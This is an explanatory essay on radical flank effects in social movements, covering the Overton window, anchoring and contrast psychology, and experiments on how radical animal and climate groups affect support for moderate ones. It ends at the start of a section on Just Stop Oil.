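# How radical advocacy groups change which demands seem reasonable

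## What radical groups are said to do to public debate

Most social movements contain groups that want different amounts of change. In animal advocacy, one group may ask people to stop eating animals while another asks only that farms treat animals less cruelly. Campaigners and scholars have long claimed that the call to end meat-eating helps the call for kinder farming, because kinder farming sounds modest by comparison and people who would once have dismissed it begin to find it reasonable. Scholars of social movements call a group a radical flank if its demands or tactics are clearly more extreme than those of the other groups in its movement. Its effect on the moderate groups is called the radical flank effect, which is positive if the moderates gain and negative if they lose.

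Radical groups are said to make moderate demands seem more reasonable, but they may instead make a whole movement look foolish or dangerous, which may hurt the moderates. Either explanation is easy to give afterwards for almost any campaign, successful or not. Testing them requires specifying exactly what the radicals did, who was watching, and what changed.

### Where the terms come from

Jo Freeman, a political scientist who had belonged to one of the first women's liberation groups in the United States, used the phrase "radical flank" in her 1975 book *The Politics of Women's Liberation*. She meant the more revolutionary women's groups, "against which other feminist organizations and individuals could appear respectable". According to Chenoweth and Schock's summary of her argument in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2017), she also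 thought that socialist and lesbian feminists strengthened the bargaining power of reform organisations such as the National Organization for Women by pushing for more than moderates would attempt. This is a separate effect, because a group can look respectable and still get nothing from a legislature.

The sociologist Herbert Haines turned Freeman's image into a research question. He introduced the term "radical flank effect" in a 1984 article on the American civil rights movement and developed it in a 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*. Many people at the time believed that Black militants had provoked a backlash among whites and so damaged the mainstream organisations. In *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of the book, Morgan (1990) explains that Haines tested this belief by looking at the money these organisations received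 from outside the movement. Haines defined the effect to include both help and harm to moderates. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Radical Flank Effects*, he described the effects as processes that involve radicals, moderates and outside parties. Much of the effect has to run through outsiders such as donors, voters, officials and employers, who see both kinds of group and treat the moderates differently as a result.

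### What Overton meant by his window

Discussions of radical flanks now usually also use the term "Overton window". The idea came from Joseph Overton, a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the center, prospective donors in the 1990s asked why they should give to an organisation that could not pass laws instead of to political campaigns. Overton replied that politicians can support only a limited range of policies without endangering their careers, and that a think tank can work to change that range. He called it "the window of political possibilities". His colleagues renamed it after he died in a plane crash in 2003.

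Overton's original sketch still exists. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Where the 'Overton Window' Came to Life*, an article from the Center's own news service, describes a sheet of yellow legal paper with the numbers 0 to 100 down the side and a piece of plastic with a slot that showed only 30 to 60. Anyone who wanted a 20 per cent tax rate would have to slide the plastic until it showed 20 to 50. Russell (2006), the Center's earliest article on the idea for general readers, used an example Overton liked, school choice in Michigan. In the 1980s a politician there could propose small changes to the rules on home schooling, but could not seriously consider charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently. By the time Russell wrote, politicians could back charter schools without losing at the polls, and restricting home schooling had become unwise, so the window had moved at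 both edges.

The window describes a limit on politicians. It is narrower than the range of opinions that people hold or dare to voice, and a policy outside it may be excellent. Its edges are also uncertain. Joseph Lehman, Overton's friend and later the Center's president, concedes in The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window* that placing them is "a judgment call", and that the concept lends "a slight appearance of precision" to what might otherwise seem a guess. Showing that a campaign shifted the window is therefore hard, since there is no agreed way to establish where it stood beforehand. Journalists use proxies instead. A New York Times article, reprinted as Pulse Uganda's *How the politically unthinkable can become mainstream* (2024), counted Senate co-sponsors for Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to give every American public health insurance. There were none in 2013 and 16 four years later.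 The increase is a fair sign that the ambitious bill had become safer to support, but it doesn't show whether milder health bills benefited.

According to the Mackinac Center, the window moves mostly through "the slow evolution of societal values and norms". Lehman (2009) called it "a rare and special case" for politicians to move it themselves. He wrote that social change generally comes first, then political change, then policy. In his Daily Wire article, he added that no single mechanism shifts the window, but that a shift always involves persuading people to prefer a new policy or at least accept it. His example of the COVID-19 pandemic doesn't quite fit this account, because governments closed businesses and restricted gatherings almost overnight, before advocates had done much persuading.

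In this account, an extreme proposal never helps by making a milder one look good. The Times article, which draws on an interview with Lehman, rejects that reading outright and calls the window "a description, not a tactic". That is nearly what Overton meant, but he was raising money for work that was supposed to move the window, and Russell advises a think tank whose favoured policy lies outside the window to shift it. The method they had in mind was to convince people that the unpopular policy was good. Even for that method, the Center offers illustrations but no test.

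Activists and television presenters have taken up a different version of Overton's idea. *The myth of the Overton Window*, an essay in the American politics newsletter Slow Boring, calls it a "mutant" strain and quotes an example from Beautiful Trouble, a source of advice for activists. The example concerns a public option, a government health plan that people could choose instead of private insurance. Beautiful Trouble advises supporters of the public option to promote campaigners for single-payer care, in which one public insurer covers everybody, because that option will then look conservative by comparison. On Overton's account, advocates have to win people over to the bold idea they want enacted, whereas on the popular account people only have to hear a bold idea for a milder one to seem moderate.

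The Slow Boring essay accepts that such comparisons sometimes work. It says Joe Biden's 2020 health plan came to seem fairly moderate largely because Sanders had campaigned so hard for single-payer in 2016. It argues that this advocacy was useful because single-payer is a sensible policy that several countries already have, but that "Abolish the police" did nothing for more modest police reforms and made Democratic leaders want to avoid the whole subject. Two cases chosen by a critic of the tactic cannot settle much, but they show a disagreement that evidence could resolve about whether people must find an extreme demand credible before it can help a milder one.

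### Radical in what, and compared with whom

"Radical" and "moderate" are relative terms. Haines ties them to how legitimate outside audiences consider a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics, so the same proposal can be radical in one place and ordinary in another. Single-payer health care, for example, is a daring position for an American politician but is the existing system in Canada. In a 1971 article, which the women's movement history website CWLU Herstory carries as *The Women's Liberation Movement*, Freeman called it a mistake to sort feminist groups into "reformist" and "radical". Calling a group moderate only compares it with others in the same movement and does not imply that the group is right or sensible.

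Haines's definition makes cause and effect hard to separate. If a group counts as moderate because audiences find it legitimate, then a group that gains legitimacy from the presence of a radical group becomes more moderate by definition. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing in advance what each group asks for and what it does. Even then, groups change over time. Dillard (2002), in *The rhetorical dimensions of radical flank effects*, studied whether two long-established moderate organisations, the Humane Society of the United States and the Sierra Club, changed their own arguments after People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals and Earth First! emerged. If a moderate group grows bolder in this way, its popularity may stay level while its earlier, milder demand disappears.

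The word "radical" also covers three kinds of difference that Chenoweth and Schock found in the literature: the methods a group uses, the extent of the change it seeks, and its rhetoric, including how willing it is to compromise. The most important distinction here is between a group's demands (what it asks for) and its tactics (how it presses for them). In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran an experiment with invented animal rights groups, varying demands and tactics separately to give four combinations.

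| | Moderate tactics | Radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Mild demand: better conditions on factory farms, and less meat-eating | The group holds peaceful marches and teach-ins | The group blocks traffic and throws animal blood over meat delivery trucks |
| Extreme demand: an end to all human use of animals for food and other products | The group holds peaceful marches and teach-ins | The group blocks traffic and throws animal blood over meat delivery trucks |

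Outside the laboratory, extreme demands and extreme tactics tend to occur together, and Simpson and colleagues note that earlier research had not tried to separate them. The distinction matters because Overton had in mind advocacy that combines extreme demands with moderate tactics, such as a think tank arguing politely for abolishing a tax. Much of the research on radical flanks deals with riots, sabotage or armed struggle. Chenoweth and Schock, for instance, compared nonviolent campaigns with and without armed groups operating alongside them, and every campaign in their data already sought something as drastic as the removal of a government or independence. Their comparison therefore concerns the effect of violence and is little help in judging whether peacefully asking for more makes a smaller request easier to grant.

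### Four outcomes and four mechanisms

When people say that radicals "helped", they may mean any of four things.

- Moderates look less extreme. Researchers can measure this by asking people to rate how radical a group seems.
- The moderate group gains support, in the form of approval, members, signatures or donations.
- The policy gains support. More people want the reform itself, whatever they think of the organisations behind it.
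- Those in power concede something, such as a law, a company pledge or a seat in negotiations.

A movement can gain a milder image, popularity, public demand for its aims or a change in the law without gaining the others, and it can gain on one while losing on another. The American civil rights movement of the 1960s is the standard example. Haines found that moderate organisations received more outside money as militancy grew. Chenoweth and Schock contrast his work with that of the political scientist Omar Wasow, who studied voting in thousands of American counties in the 1960s and 1970s. Wasow found that people who lived near violent protests were more likely to vote Republican. In national surveys, more violent protest led more respondents to name "law and order" as the country's greatest priority, whereas more nonviolent protest led more to name civil rights. Both findings can be true.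 Donors gave more to the moderate groups while voters moved away from the cause those groups supported, so a researcher who looked only at the groups' finances would have reported a success.

Concessions can also diverge from public opinion. In a comment on the publisher's page for Haines's 1988 book, the sociologist J. Craig Jenkins allowed that radicals may cause a backlash but argued that they still open the way to change by putting pressure on elites. Whether radicals appear to win concessions also depends on how strictly researchers define a concession. Chenoweth and Schock counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved all its stated aims within a year of its peak, and counted partial successes as failures. That rule is reasonable for revolutions, but it would count a campaign to end meat-eating as a failure even if it won a ban on small cages.

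Scholars and campaigners have proposed four main ways a radical group could change which demands seem reasonable. First, a milder demand may seem smaller to people who have just heard an extreme one than it would alone. This effect is called contrast, though in everyday speech people often call it anchoring. Second, hearing a demand made openly may change perceived norms, or people's beliefs about what others think or approve of, and make them readier to voice the demand or accept it. Third, authorities who face disruption or fear something worse may bargain with the moderates and grant them part of what they want. Fourth, people may take the radicals as typical of the whole movement and turn against the moderates as well, through guilt by association.

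## How one demand changes the way another is judged

A call to abolish animal farming can make a ban on cages seem modest by contrast, without changing what listeners want for animals. It can also change what they want, so that they come to favour stricter farm laws, which psychologists call anchoring. Moderates benefit from both effects.

The opposite of contrast is guilt by association, which psychologists call assimilation. It occurs when the anti-cage campaigners look more extreme beside the abolitionists than they would alone.

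### Anchoring and the listener's own view

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from outside politics. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate figures that few of them knew, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who started from 10 and 45 per cent among people who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

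Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from whatever number is to hand, adjust it towards what seems right, and stop too early. The starting number can be one they calculate themselves. High-school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The first few multiplications yield a bigger number when the sequence begins with 8. Both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320.

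Anchoring might affect how people respond to a campaign. A listener who hears the demand for abolition would start from it, move back towards what they already thought, and stop slightly short, so they would end up wanting slightly stricter laws than before. The wheel experiment is weak evidence for this, because its participants had little idea of the answer and had to compare it with the wheel's number before guessing. Someone with a settled opinion about farming doesn't have to make such a comparison and can dismiss abolition immediately. Anchoring is more plausible when the demand is a number on which people have no firm view, such as how many years farmers should get to phase out cages.

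Research on persuasion does not settle the matter. Sherif, in *On the Relevance of Social Psychology*, complained that laboratory studies gave conflicting results on how far a message should be from the listener's own position to be most persuasive. In some studies, the more distant the message, the more people changed their minds. In others, moderately distant messages changed the most minds.

### Contrast, assimilation and distance

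In simple physical judgements, a comparison can shift ratings toward itself when it is close to the things being judged and away from itself when it is far from them. Sherif, Taub and Hovland (1958), in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, had six students lift hidden weights of 55 to 141 grams and rate each one from 1 (lightest) to 6 (heaviest). In later sessions, the students first lifted an extra weight before each one, which they were told to call a 6. When the extra weight was 141 grams, the same as the heaviest in the set, they rated the weights as heavier than before (assimilation). When it was much heavier, up to 347 grams, they rated the same weights as lighter (contrast) and used a narrower range of ratings. Two smaller experiments with light comparison weights gave a similar pattern.

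Six students is a tiny sample, although each made 3,000 judgements and all six showed the effects with only minor variation. A bigger problem is that the ratings could change even if the weights felt the same. Once the experimenters had called a 347-gram weight a 6, a student had reason to give 141 grams a lower number just because the scale now had to cover a wider range. Similarly, a person who has just rated an abolitionist group 7 out of 7 for extremeness may give an anti-cage group 3 instead of 4 to leave room between them, without being any more willing to sign the anti-cage group's petition.

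Sherif and his co-authors hoped their experiment with weights would help explain how opinions change. They imagined someone who thinks peaceful atomic power is five years away and hears that experts expect it to take at least ten. That person may raise their estimate to six or seven. But when a message is too far from what people already believe, they may reject it and hold their original view more firmly, which psychologists call a boomerang effect.

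In *Social judgment* (1961), Sherif and Hovland turned these ideas into a theory of attitudes, known as social judgement theory. In this theory, a person's own position is the main reference point, and around it lies a range of positions the person finds acceptable. People hear a statement near their own view as closer than it is, and a distant one as further away. The listener therefore has a reference point before any radical group appears, and the group's demand has to compete with it. Sherif and Hovland had also found that people with extreme opinions sorted statements on an issue into very few categories and put a disproportionate number in some of them. A committed opponent of farm regulation might well put "ban cages" and "ban farms" in the same category and notice no contrast between them.

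### Whether listeners lump the groups together

Distance alone can't explain why one person sees an anti-cage group as the sensible alternative to abolitionists while another sees the two as the same people. Schwarz and Bless (2007) argue in *Mental Construal Processes* that the judgement depends on how people use the comparison case. To judge anything, a person forms a mental picture of it and another of a standard to compare it with. The judgement moves towards the comparison case if that case becomes part of the picture of the thing being judged, and away from it if it becomes part of the standard.

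The same two psychologists had tested this idea on a political scandal (Bless and Schwarz, 1991, *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*). Thirty-two students at the University of Mannheim, none of whom preferred any party, rated their trust in politicians on an 11-point scale. Half of them first named politicians involved in the Barschel affair, a West German scandal somewhat like Watergate. Thinking about the affair lowered trust in politicians in general from 5.0 to 3.4, but raised average trust in three particular politicians who had no part in it from 4.9 to 5.6. The disgraced politicians lower the rating of politicians in general because they belong to that group, while an individual politician is compared with them and looks better as a result.

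The gain for individuals was small and fell just short of statistical significance, with only eight students in each group. But the pattern suggests that a radical group could damage the reputation of "animal activists" while improving that of one moderate organisation. A poll that asked about only one of them would miss the effect on the other.

The order of the questions mattered too. Students who had thought about the scandal and rated the three individuals first then rated politicians in general more highly than students who hadn't thought about it (5.5 versus 4.1), because their first answer carried over into their second. A moderate group may therefore be rated more highly when an interviewer asks about the group before the movement. Bless and Schwarz also expected a scandal to hurt unknown politicians, because people have no separate picture of them and judge them by their view of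 politicians in general. They didn't test this, but a moderate group that few people have heard of would be in the same position.

Small cues can change whether people include a comparison case or set it apart. Schwarz and Bless describe an experiment in which first-year students recalled a good or bad event from the previous two years. Recalling a good event normally made them more satisfied with their present lives, but it made them less satisfied when the instructions specified an event from before they arrived at university. A shared label can instead lead people to group cases together. In another experiment, ratings of two people's attractiveness moved together when both had the same college major and apart when they did not. Presentation also matters, since people rated a face as more attractive if they had just seen less attractive ones, but as less attractive if it appeared beside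 a less attractive one.

Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who later admitted to inventing data, co-edited the book containing this chapter, and the chapter cites some of his experiments. The findings on scandals, faces and college majors come from other researchers.

If these results apply to political movements, people would be more likely to group moderates and radicals together when they share a name or march under the same banner, and to see them as separate when the moderates publicly disown the radicals. A news photograph of both groups at one demonstration presents them side by side. Simpson and colleagues described one group to participants straight after the other, and they accept that this may have favoured contrast. They also expect that opponents could weaken or even reverse the benefit to moderates if they succeed in linking the two groups.

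Contrast also requires people to be thinking about the quality being judged. Bless and Schwarz point out that a question about Uwe Barschel's date of birth would have brought him to mind but probably wouldn't have made other politicians look more trustworthy. Similarly, a group notorious for throwing blood over lorries may make peaceful marchers seem gentle without changing people's opinion of a cage ban.

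Both effects shrink as people think of more examples. In *Reducing context effects by adding context information*, Bless, Igou and colleagues found that thinking of an untrustworthy politician lowered trust in politicians generally and raised trust in individual politicians, but both effects were weaker when people also thought of other politicians. One radical group should therefore have less effect in a familiar debate with many groups than in a new one, where it may be the only group people can name.

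### A worked example

Suppose a scale of strictness for farm laws runs from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete ban on farming animals). One listener wants the law at 3 and will accept demands up to 2 points stricter, so her limit is 5. The moderates ask for 5.5 and the radicals for 9. If she has never heard of the radicals, she rejects the moderates' demand because it is half a point above her limit.

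Now suppose the radicals' demand pulls her own preference 10 per cent of the way towards it. The distance from 3 to 9 is 6, so her preference rises by 0.6 to 3.6 and her limit rises to 5.6. She still sees the moderate demand as a 5.5, so she accepts it.

With contrast, her preference stays at 3 and her limit at 5. The moderate demand is 3.5 points from the radical one, and a contrast of 15 per cent makes it seem about 0.52 points further away. She therefore sees it as 4.98, just within her limit, and accepts it. With assimilation of the same size, she sees it as 6.03 and rejects it by a wider margin than before.

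| Effect of the radicals' demand | Her limit | How the moderate demand looks | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5.5 | Rejects |
| Anchoring, 10% | 5.6 | 5.5 | Accepts |
| Contrast, 15% | 5 | 4.98 | Accepts |
| Assimilation, 15% | 5 | 6.03 | Rejects |
| Anchoring, 10%, with assimilation, 15% | 5.6 | 6.03 | Rejects |

The percentages are invented. They show that small shifts can change the answer when a demand is close to someone's limit. Shifts this small would not help a moderate group that asked this listener for 7. Anchoring and assimilation can also happen together, as in the last row. After hearing the radicals, she may want somewhat stricter laws but still refuse the moderates because she now takes them for radicals. To offset that much assimilation, anchoring would have to move her preference about 17 per cent of the way to 9.

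The same reasoning fits in one line. Let *p* be the policy she prefers, *t* the extra strictness she will tolerate, *m* the moderate demand and *r* the radical one. With an anchoring pull of *a* and a contrast of *c*, both written as fractions, she accepts the moderate demand if

*m* − *c*(*r* − *m*) ≤ *p* + *a*(*r* − *p*) + *t*.

Assimilation corresponds to a negative *c*. The research gives no reason to think that *a* and *c* are fixed. In the weight experiment *c* changed sign with distance, in the scandal experiment it changed sign with the question, and some persuasion studies suggest that *a* falls when *r* is very far away. If both were fixed positive numbers, a more extreme *r* would always help the moderates, and radicals would help them most by asking for as much as they could think of.

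Moderates can also lose some of their own supporters through contrast. Someone who would like the law to stand at 7 and will accept demands up to 1.5 points milder will back 5.5 but nothing milder. If contrast makes 5.5 look like 4.98, that person may decide the moderates are too timid to support.

### Choosing the middle option

In 1989 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson described a related pattern in consumer choice, the compromise effect, in which an option tends to gain buyers when a more extreme option makes it the middle one. In an experiment he and Tversky published in 1992, people choosing between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one split evenly. When other people could also choose a third camera that was better still and cost far more, 57 per cent took the middle one, 22 per cent the cheapest and 21 per cent the most expensive. Among those in the second group who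 chose one of the original two cameras, 72 per cent took the more expensive one, compared with 50 per cent in the first group.

Simonson argues that people choose the middle option because they look for reasons to justify a choice, and a compromise is easy to justify. The effect doesn't require anyone to misjudge the middle camera's price. In politics, a ban on cages is the bold option when the only alternative is keeping the current law, but it becomes the compromise when abolition is also on the list.

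The effect may not carry over if people don't treat abolition as one of the choices. A fifth of the people who saw three cameras chose the most expensive, so it was a serious option. A demand that almost everybody considers impossible may not make a moderate one look like the middle option. Opponents can also use the effect. If a farm lobby calls for the repeal of existing welfare rules, the current law looks like a compromise between repeal and a cage ban, which puts the moderates back at one end.

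### Asking for too much first

The experiments campaigners most often have in mind are about the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested it in 1975 on 72 students at Arizona State University, in three groups of 24. They asked one group to take some young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and about 17 per cent agreed. They asked a second group to volunteer every week for two years at a juvenile detention centre and, after the students refused, asked them about the zoo trip. Half agreed.

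The third group is the most relevant to radical flanks. These students heard about the two-year commitment and the zoo trip together and could agree to either, so they could compare the two requests, but nobody retreated from the extreme one. Six of them, a quarter of the group, agreed to the trip, compared with four of those who heard about the trip alone. With groups this small, that difference is almost no evidence of an effect. The large increase came when the same person asked for the two-year commitment, accepted a refusal and then asked for the trip. Cialdini and colleagues attributed it to reciprocity, the rule that people should answer a concession with one of their own.

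The basic result has held up well. Oliver Genschow and his colleagues repeated the experiment 45 years later with 410 people on the University of Cologne campus and found almost exactly the same pattern (SPSP, *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*). Across the whole literature, though, the effect is much smaller. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, put the correlation (*r*) between using the technique and getting agreement at 0.15 even in the best conditions, whereas in the original experiment it works out at about 0.35. They found that the technique worked only for socially worthy causes and only if the second request came soon after the first.

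The most recent meta-analysis, *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), found an effect size of 0.14 for whether people say yes, from 89 comparisons, and 0.08 for whether they do what was asked, from 53. If about half of all those approached say yes, 0.14 corresponds to 57 per cent saying yes when the technique is used and 43 per cent when it isn't. If about half do what was asked, 0.08 corresponds to 54 and 46 per cent. A campaign can therefore expect the technique to increase agreement more than action.

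All of this involves one requester, whereas a movement has separate groups. The moderates never asked for abolition, so they have made no concession for the listener to return. Cialdini and colleagues tested this in a second experiment. When one person made the large request and another made the small one, about 11 per cent agreed to the small request, compared with 32 per cent of those who heard only the small request and 56 per cent of those who heard both from the same person.

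Snyder and Cunningham (1975), in *To comply or not comply*, got a similar result by telephone. They asked people to answer 50 survey questions, a request large enough to guarantee refusal, and later asked them to answer 30 for a different public service organisation. 22 per cent agreed, compared with 33 per cent of people who had received no earlier request. The groups were small enough for chance to explain the gap, and 30 questions may not have seemed much smaller a request than 50. Still, agreement was lower in both experiments, so neither suggests that a second group benefits when the first is refused.

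Some researchers think guilt or a sense of social responsibility explains the technique better than reciprocity does. On their account, people who have refused a good cause want to make up for it, so a second group that helped the same animals could benefit even though it had made no concession. But most people who read about abolitionists in the news have not refused them anything in person, so they have little to feel guilty about.

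Reciprocity could still work if listeners thought of "the activists" as one body that had asked for abolition and then settled for a cage ban. But contrast between the groups depends on listeners telling them apart, and a listener who lumps them together may see the moderates as extremists. The technique fits better where a single organisation makes an extreme demand and then asks the same people for less.

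## What experiments and surveys find about radical demands and radical tactics

Researchers study radical flanks directly by describing a radical group and a milder group from the same movement, then asking people what they think of the milder one. In most of these studies, the two groups differ only in their tactics. Simpson and colleagues also varied the radical group's demands, so their two experiments are the best suited to showing whether more radical demands alone change opinions of the milder group.

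### Two experiments, on animals and on the climate

The animal rights experiment involved 1,116 people from an online panel, with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Each person first read about one of the four versions of an invented group, which ranged from peaceful reformers to abolitionists who threw blood over delivery trucks. In the versions with radical tactics, some activists also called for violence against farmers. After rating this group, everyone read the same description of a moderate one, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held demonstrations with singing, chanting and speeches about how farm animals live. Any difference in how the four sets of participants rated the moderate group therefore came from either chance or the group they had read about first.

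The climate experiment had 1,656 participants, and this time the researchers registered their predictions in advance. One group's demands and tactics varied between versions. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. It either organised marches and teach-ins or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The moderate group, Global Warming Warning, was the same in every version. It educated the public, lobbied governments, ran petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

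Reading about radical rather than peaceful tactics raised average support for the moderate groups in both experiments, from 5.01 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale in the animal experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would rate the moderates higher than a randomly chosen person who had read about peaceful tactics about 54 times in 100. Willingness to attend the moderate climate group's events or sign its petitions also rose, from 48.9 to 53.1. Republicans liked the moderate groups less than Democrats did, but the size of the effect did not depend on party.

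The radical groups lost a lot of support because of their tactics. In the animal advocacy experiment, support for the group whose tactics varied was 3.94 when it was peaceful and 2.99 when it wasn't, a loss about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

Extreme demands lowered support for that group even more. Its support was 4.46 when it asked for better farm conditions and 2.53 when it asked for an end to all use of animals. But averaged over peaceful and radical tactics, extreme demands changed support for the moderates by less than 0.05 points on the 7-point scale and about half a point on the 100-point scale, and neither change was statistically significant.

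Simpson and colleagues also asked about support for the wider cause, including whether people would eat less meat and whether they backed various climate policies. They found no sign that radical tactics reduced this support and reported no increase either, although the moderate organisations became slightly more popular.

### A peaceful group with an extreme demand

The averages above combine peaceful and violent groups. Campaigners who think calls for abolition help win cage bans usually have a peaceful group in mind, so we need to look at each of the four versions separately.

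| What people read about first | Support for the moderates, animals (7-point scale) | Support for the moderates, climate (100-point scale) | How radical the moderates' aims seemed, animals | How radical the moderates' aims seemed, climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild demand, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 | 2.20 | 23.4 |
| Extreme demand, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 | 2.15 | 22.9 |
| Mild demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 | 2.03 | 19.8 |
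| Extreme demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 | 1.99 | 18.3 |

When the other group was peaceful, support for the moderates was higher if that group made an extreme demand (5.12 versus 4.90 for animals, and 70.2 versus 68.4 for the climate). If equal numbers of people read each version, these differences are about 1.5 and 0.9 times their standard errors. Both are below the ratio of about 2 that researchers normally require for statistical significance.

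It is still quite possible that extreme demands help moderates slightly. The differences in the two experiments are 0.13 and 0.06 standard deviations. Their average, with more weight on the larger experiment, is about 0.09, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.19. That range includes both zero and 0.14, the effect of radical tactics, so the experiments don't prove that extreme demands do nothing for moderates.

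People who had read about the peaceful abolitionists also identified more with the moderates, rating their own similarity to them at 4.28 instead of 3.89. Across the animal experiment as a whole, extreme demands produced a statistically significant increase in identification. In the climate experiment, the demands had no significant effect on identification or any other opinion of the moderate group.

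The last two columns of the table bear most directly on the popular argument that a mild demand looks milder beside an extreme one. Reading about abolition made the moderates' aims seem only slightly less radical, with ratings of 2.15 and 2.20. Reading about violent tactics made those aims look milder than reading about an extreme demand did, even though tactics have no logical bearing on aims.

One reason may be that the moderate groups were too mild to show the effect. Their ratings were already near the bottom of the scale, and neither group asked for a particular law. People Against Cruelty to Animals wanted to raise awareness of inhumane treatment, a goal that hardly anyone considers extreme. A group calling for a ban on cages would have had more room to look milder, and readers could have compared its demand directly with abolition.

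Survey experiments that asked about policies without mentioning activist groups have given more encouraging results. In six of them, political scientists found that adding an extreme proposal to a debate made mainstream policies on the same side look more centrist and increased support for them. This is closer to what Overton's popularisers have in mind than anything Simpson and colleagues tested. But these experiments don't measure how people react to the activists behind a real demand, such as abolitionists, whom the public may dislike.

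### Why tactics might count for more

Simpson and colleagues suspect that a group's actions influence the general public more than its words do. Tactics are things a group has done, whereas activists can word their aims to make a good impression. Someone outside the animal rights movement may therefore learn more about a group from seeing the blood on the trucks than from reading its mission statement.

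The experiments' results could also have arisen because the radical tactics were more radical than the radical demands. In the climate experiment, people rated the radicalness of the group's tactics at 26 out of 100 in the peaceful version and 72 in the violent one, a gap of 46 points. The gap between the mild and extreme demands was only 26 points, from 40 to 66. The animal experiment had a similar imbalance. The two kinds of rating aren't strictly comparable, but a fairer test would have compared the stone-throwing with a demand that shocked people just as much.

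To explain why the moderates gained support, the researchers propose that violent tactics make them look less radical by contrast, so people feel more similar to them and therefore support them more. Their statistical analysis fits this sequence, but they measured each step with questions asked in the same sitting and did not change any step separately. The results would look the same if people said they felt similar to the moderates because they already supported them. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier research that followed people over time, which found that identification and support affect each other, though identification has the stronger effect.

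The climate experiment also found a hint of guilt by association. People who had read about the violent group were more inclined to think that others supported the moderates, and people who believed this tended to support the moderates more themselves. Once the researchers controlled for this belief, the remaining effect of the violence on support for the moderates was negative. The benefits outweighed this negative effect, but Simpson and colleagues think that if the gap between the two descriptions had been longer, a bad impression of the radicals might have made people think less of the moderates.

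Participants always read about another group before they read about the moderates. The experiments therefore compare the effect of a radical group with that of a peaceful one, and do not show how participants would have responded to the moderates alone.

### Violent groups beside peaceful ones

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments that used a similar method. The radical groups in these experiments had the same goal as the moderate ones and differed only in using violence, so the results concern tactics alone.

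In the British experiment, 485 participants read a made-up news article about two groups protesting because a university had cut back on environmentally friendly food at its events. The larger group, PlanetVeg, held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. In one version of the article, the smaller group, SuperGreens, was also peaceful. In another, its members harassed people who ignored their petition, and its demonstration left a security guard injured. Support for PlanetVeg was 3.36 out of 7 when SuperGreens was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent, a gain of 0.50 standard deviations. This was more than three times the gain Simpson and colleagues had found.

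People also identified more with PlanetVeg when SuperGreens was violent, even though they rated PlanetVeg slightly more extreme in that case (2.32 against 2.08). This fits poorly with the idea that moderates gain because they look less radical by contrast. Perhaps people faced with two groups in a dispute sided with the one that had not hurt anybody.

The American experiment, with 455 participants, gave a weaker result. The article described campaigners for a ban on fracking in Uintah County who had split into two groups over tactics. The peaceful group, Green Uintah, hung banners and wore protest T-shirts to a speech by the mayor. In the radical version, the other group rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed equipment at a fracking site. Support for Green Uintah was 3.83 when the other group was radical and 3.56 when it was peaceful, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations that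 could easily be chance. Participants saw Green Uintah as no more or less extreme in the radical version than in the peaceful one.

In the American experiment, the clearer effect was on support for the radical group. A third version of the article made both groups violent, so Dasch and colleagues could test whether a violent group looked worse beside a peaceful one. Support for the violent group was 2.70 when the other group was also violent and 1.91 when the other group was peaceful. The British experiment showed no significant difference of this kind.

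Dasch and colleagues suggest that sympathy for the cause explains some of the variation. Among Americans who cared a lot about the environment, the peaceful group gained about half a point when there was also a violent group, while those who cared little didn't respond at all. The British participants were nearly all sympathetic, which would fit their larger response. Someone who wants fracking to continue is unlikely to join an anti-fracking group just because another one is worse. But the difference between sympathetic and unsympathetic Americans was not statistically significant (p = 0.107), so the idea needs a larger study.

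Sebastian Kane of Stanford University then repeated the British experiment with 127 American participants. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) reports a difference in support of only 0.03 standard deviations and no gain in identification with PlanetVeg. The participants did see the violent SuperGreens as more radical, so they had understood the story.

Kane chose a sample size for his replication that gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.50, the size found in the original experiment. For an effect of 0.14, he would have needed about 1,600 people. His result is therefore good evidence against a gain as large as the British one, at least among Americans, but it doesn't show whether there was a small gain or none. Kane also notes that his sample contained fewer women and conservatives than the original, and that by chance more of the people who read the peaceful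 version had degrees.

Every result so far except the British one is compatible with a true effect of about 0.14. If the effect is that size, a violent group does affect a moderate group alongside it, but only slightly, and an experiment with a few hundred people will often fail to detect the effect.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

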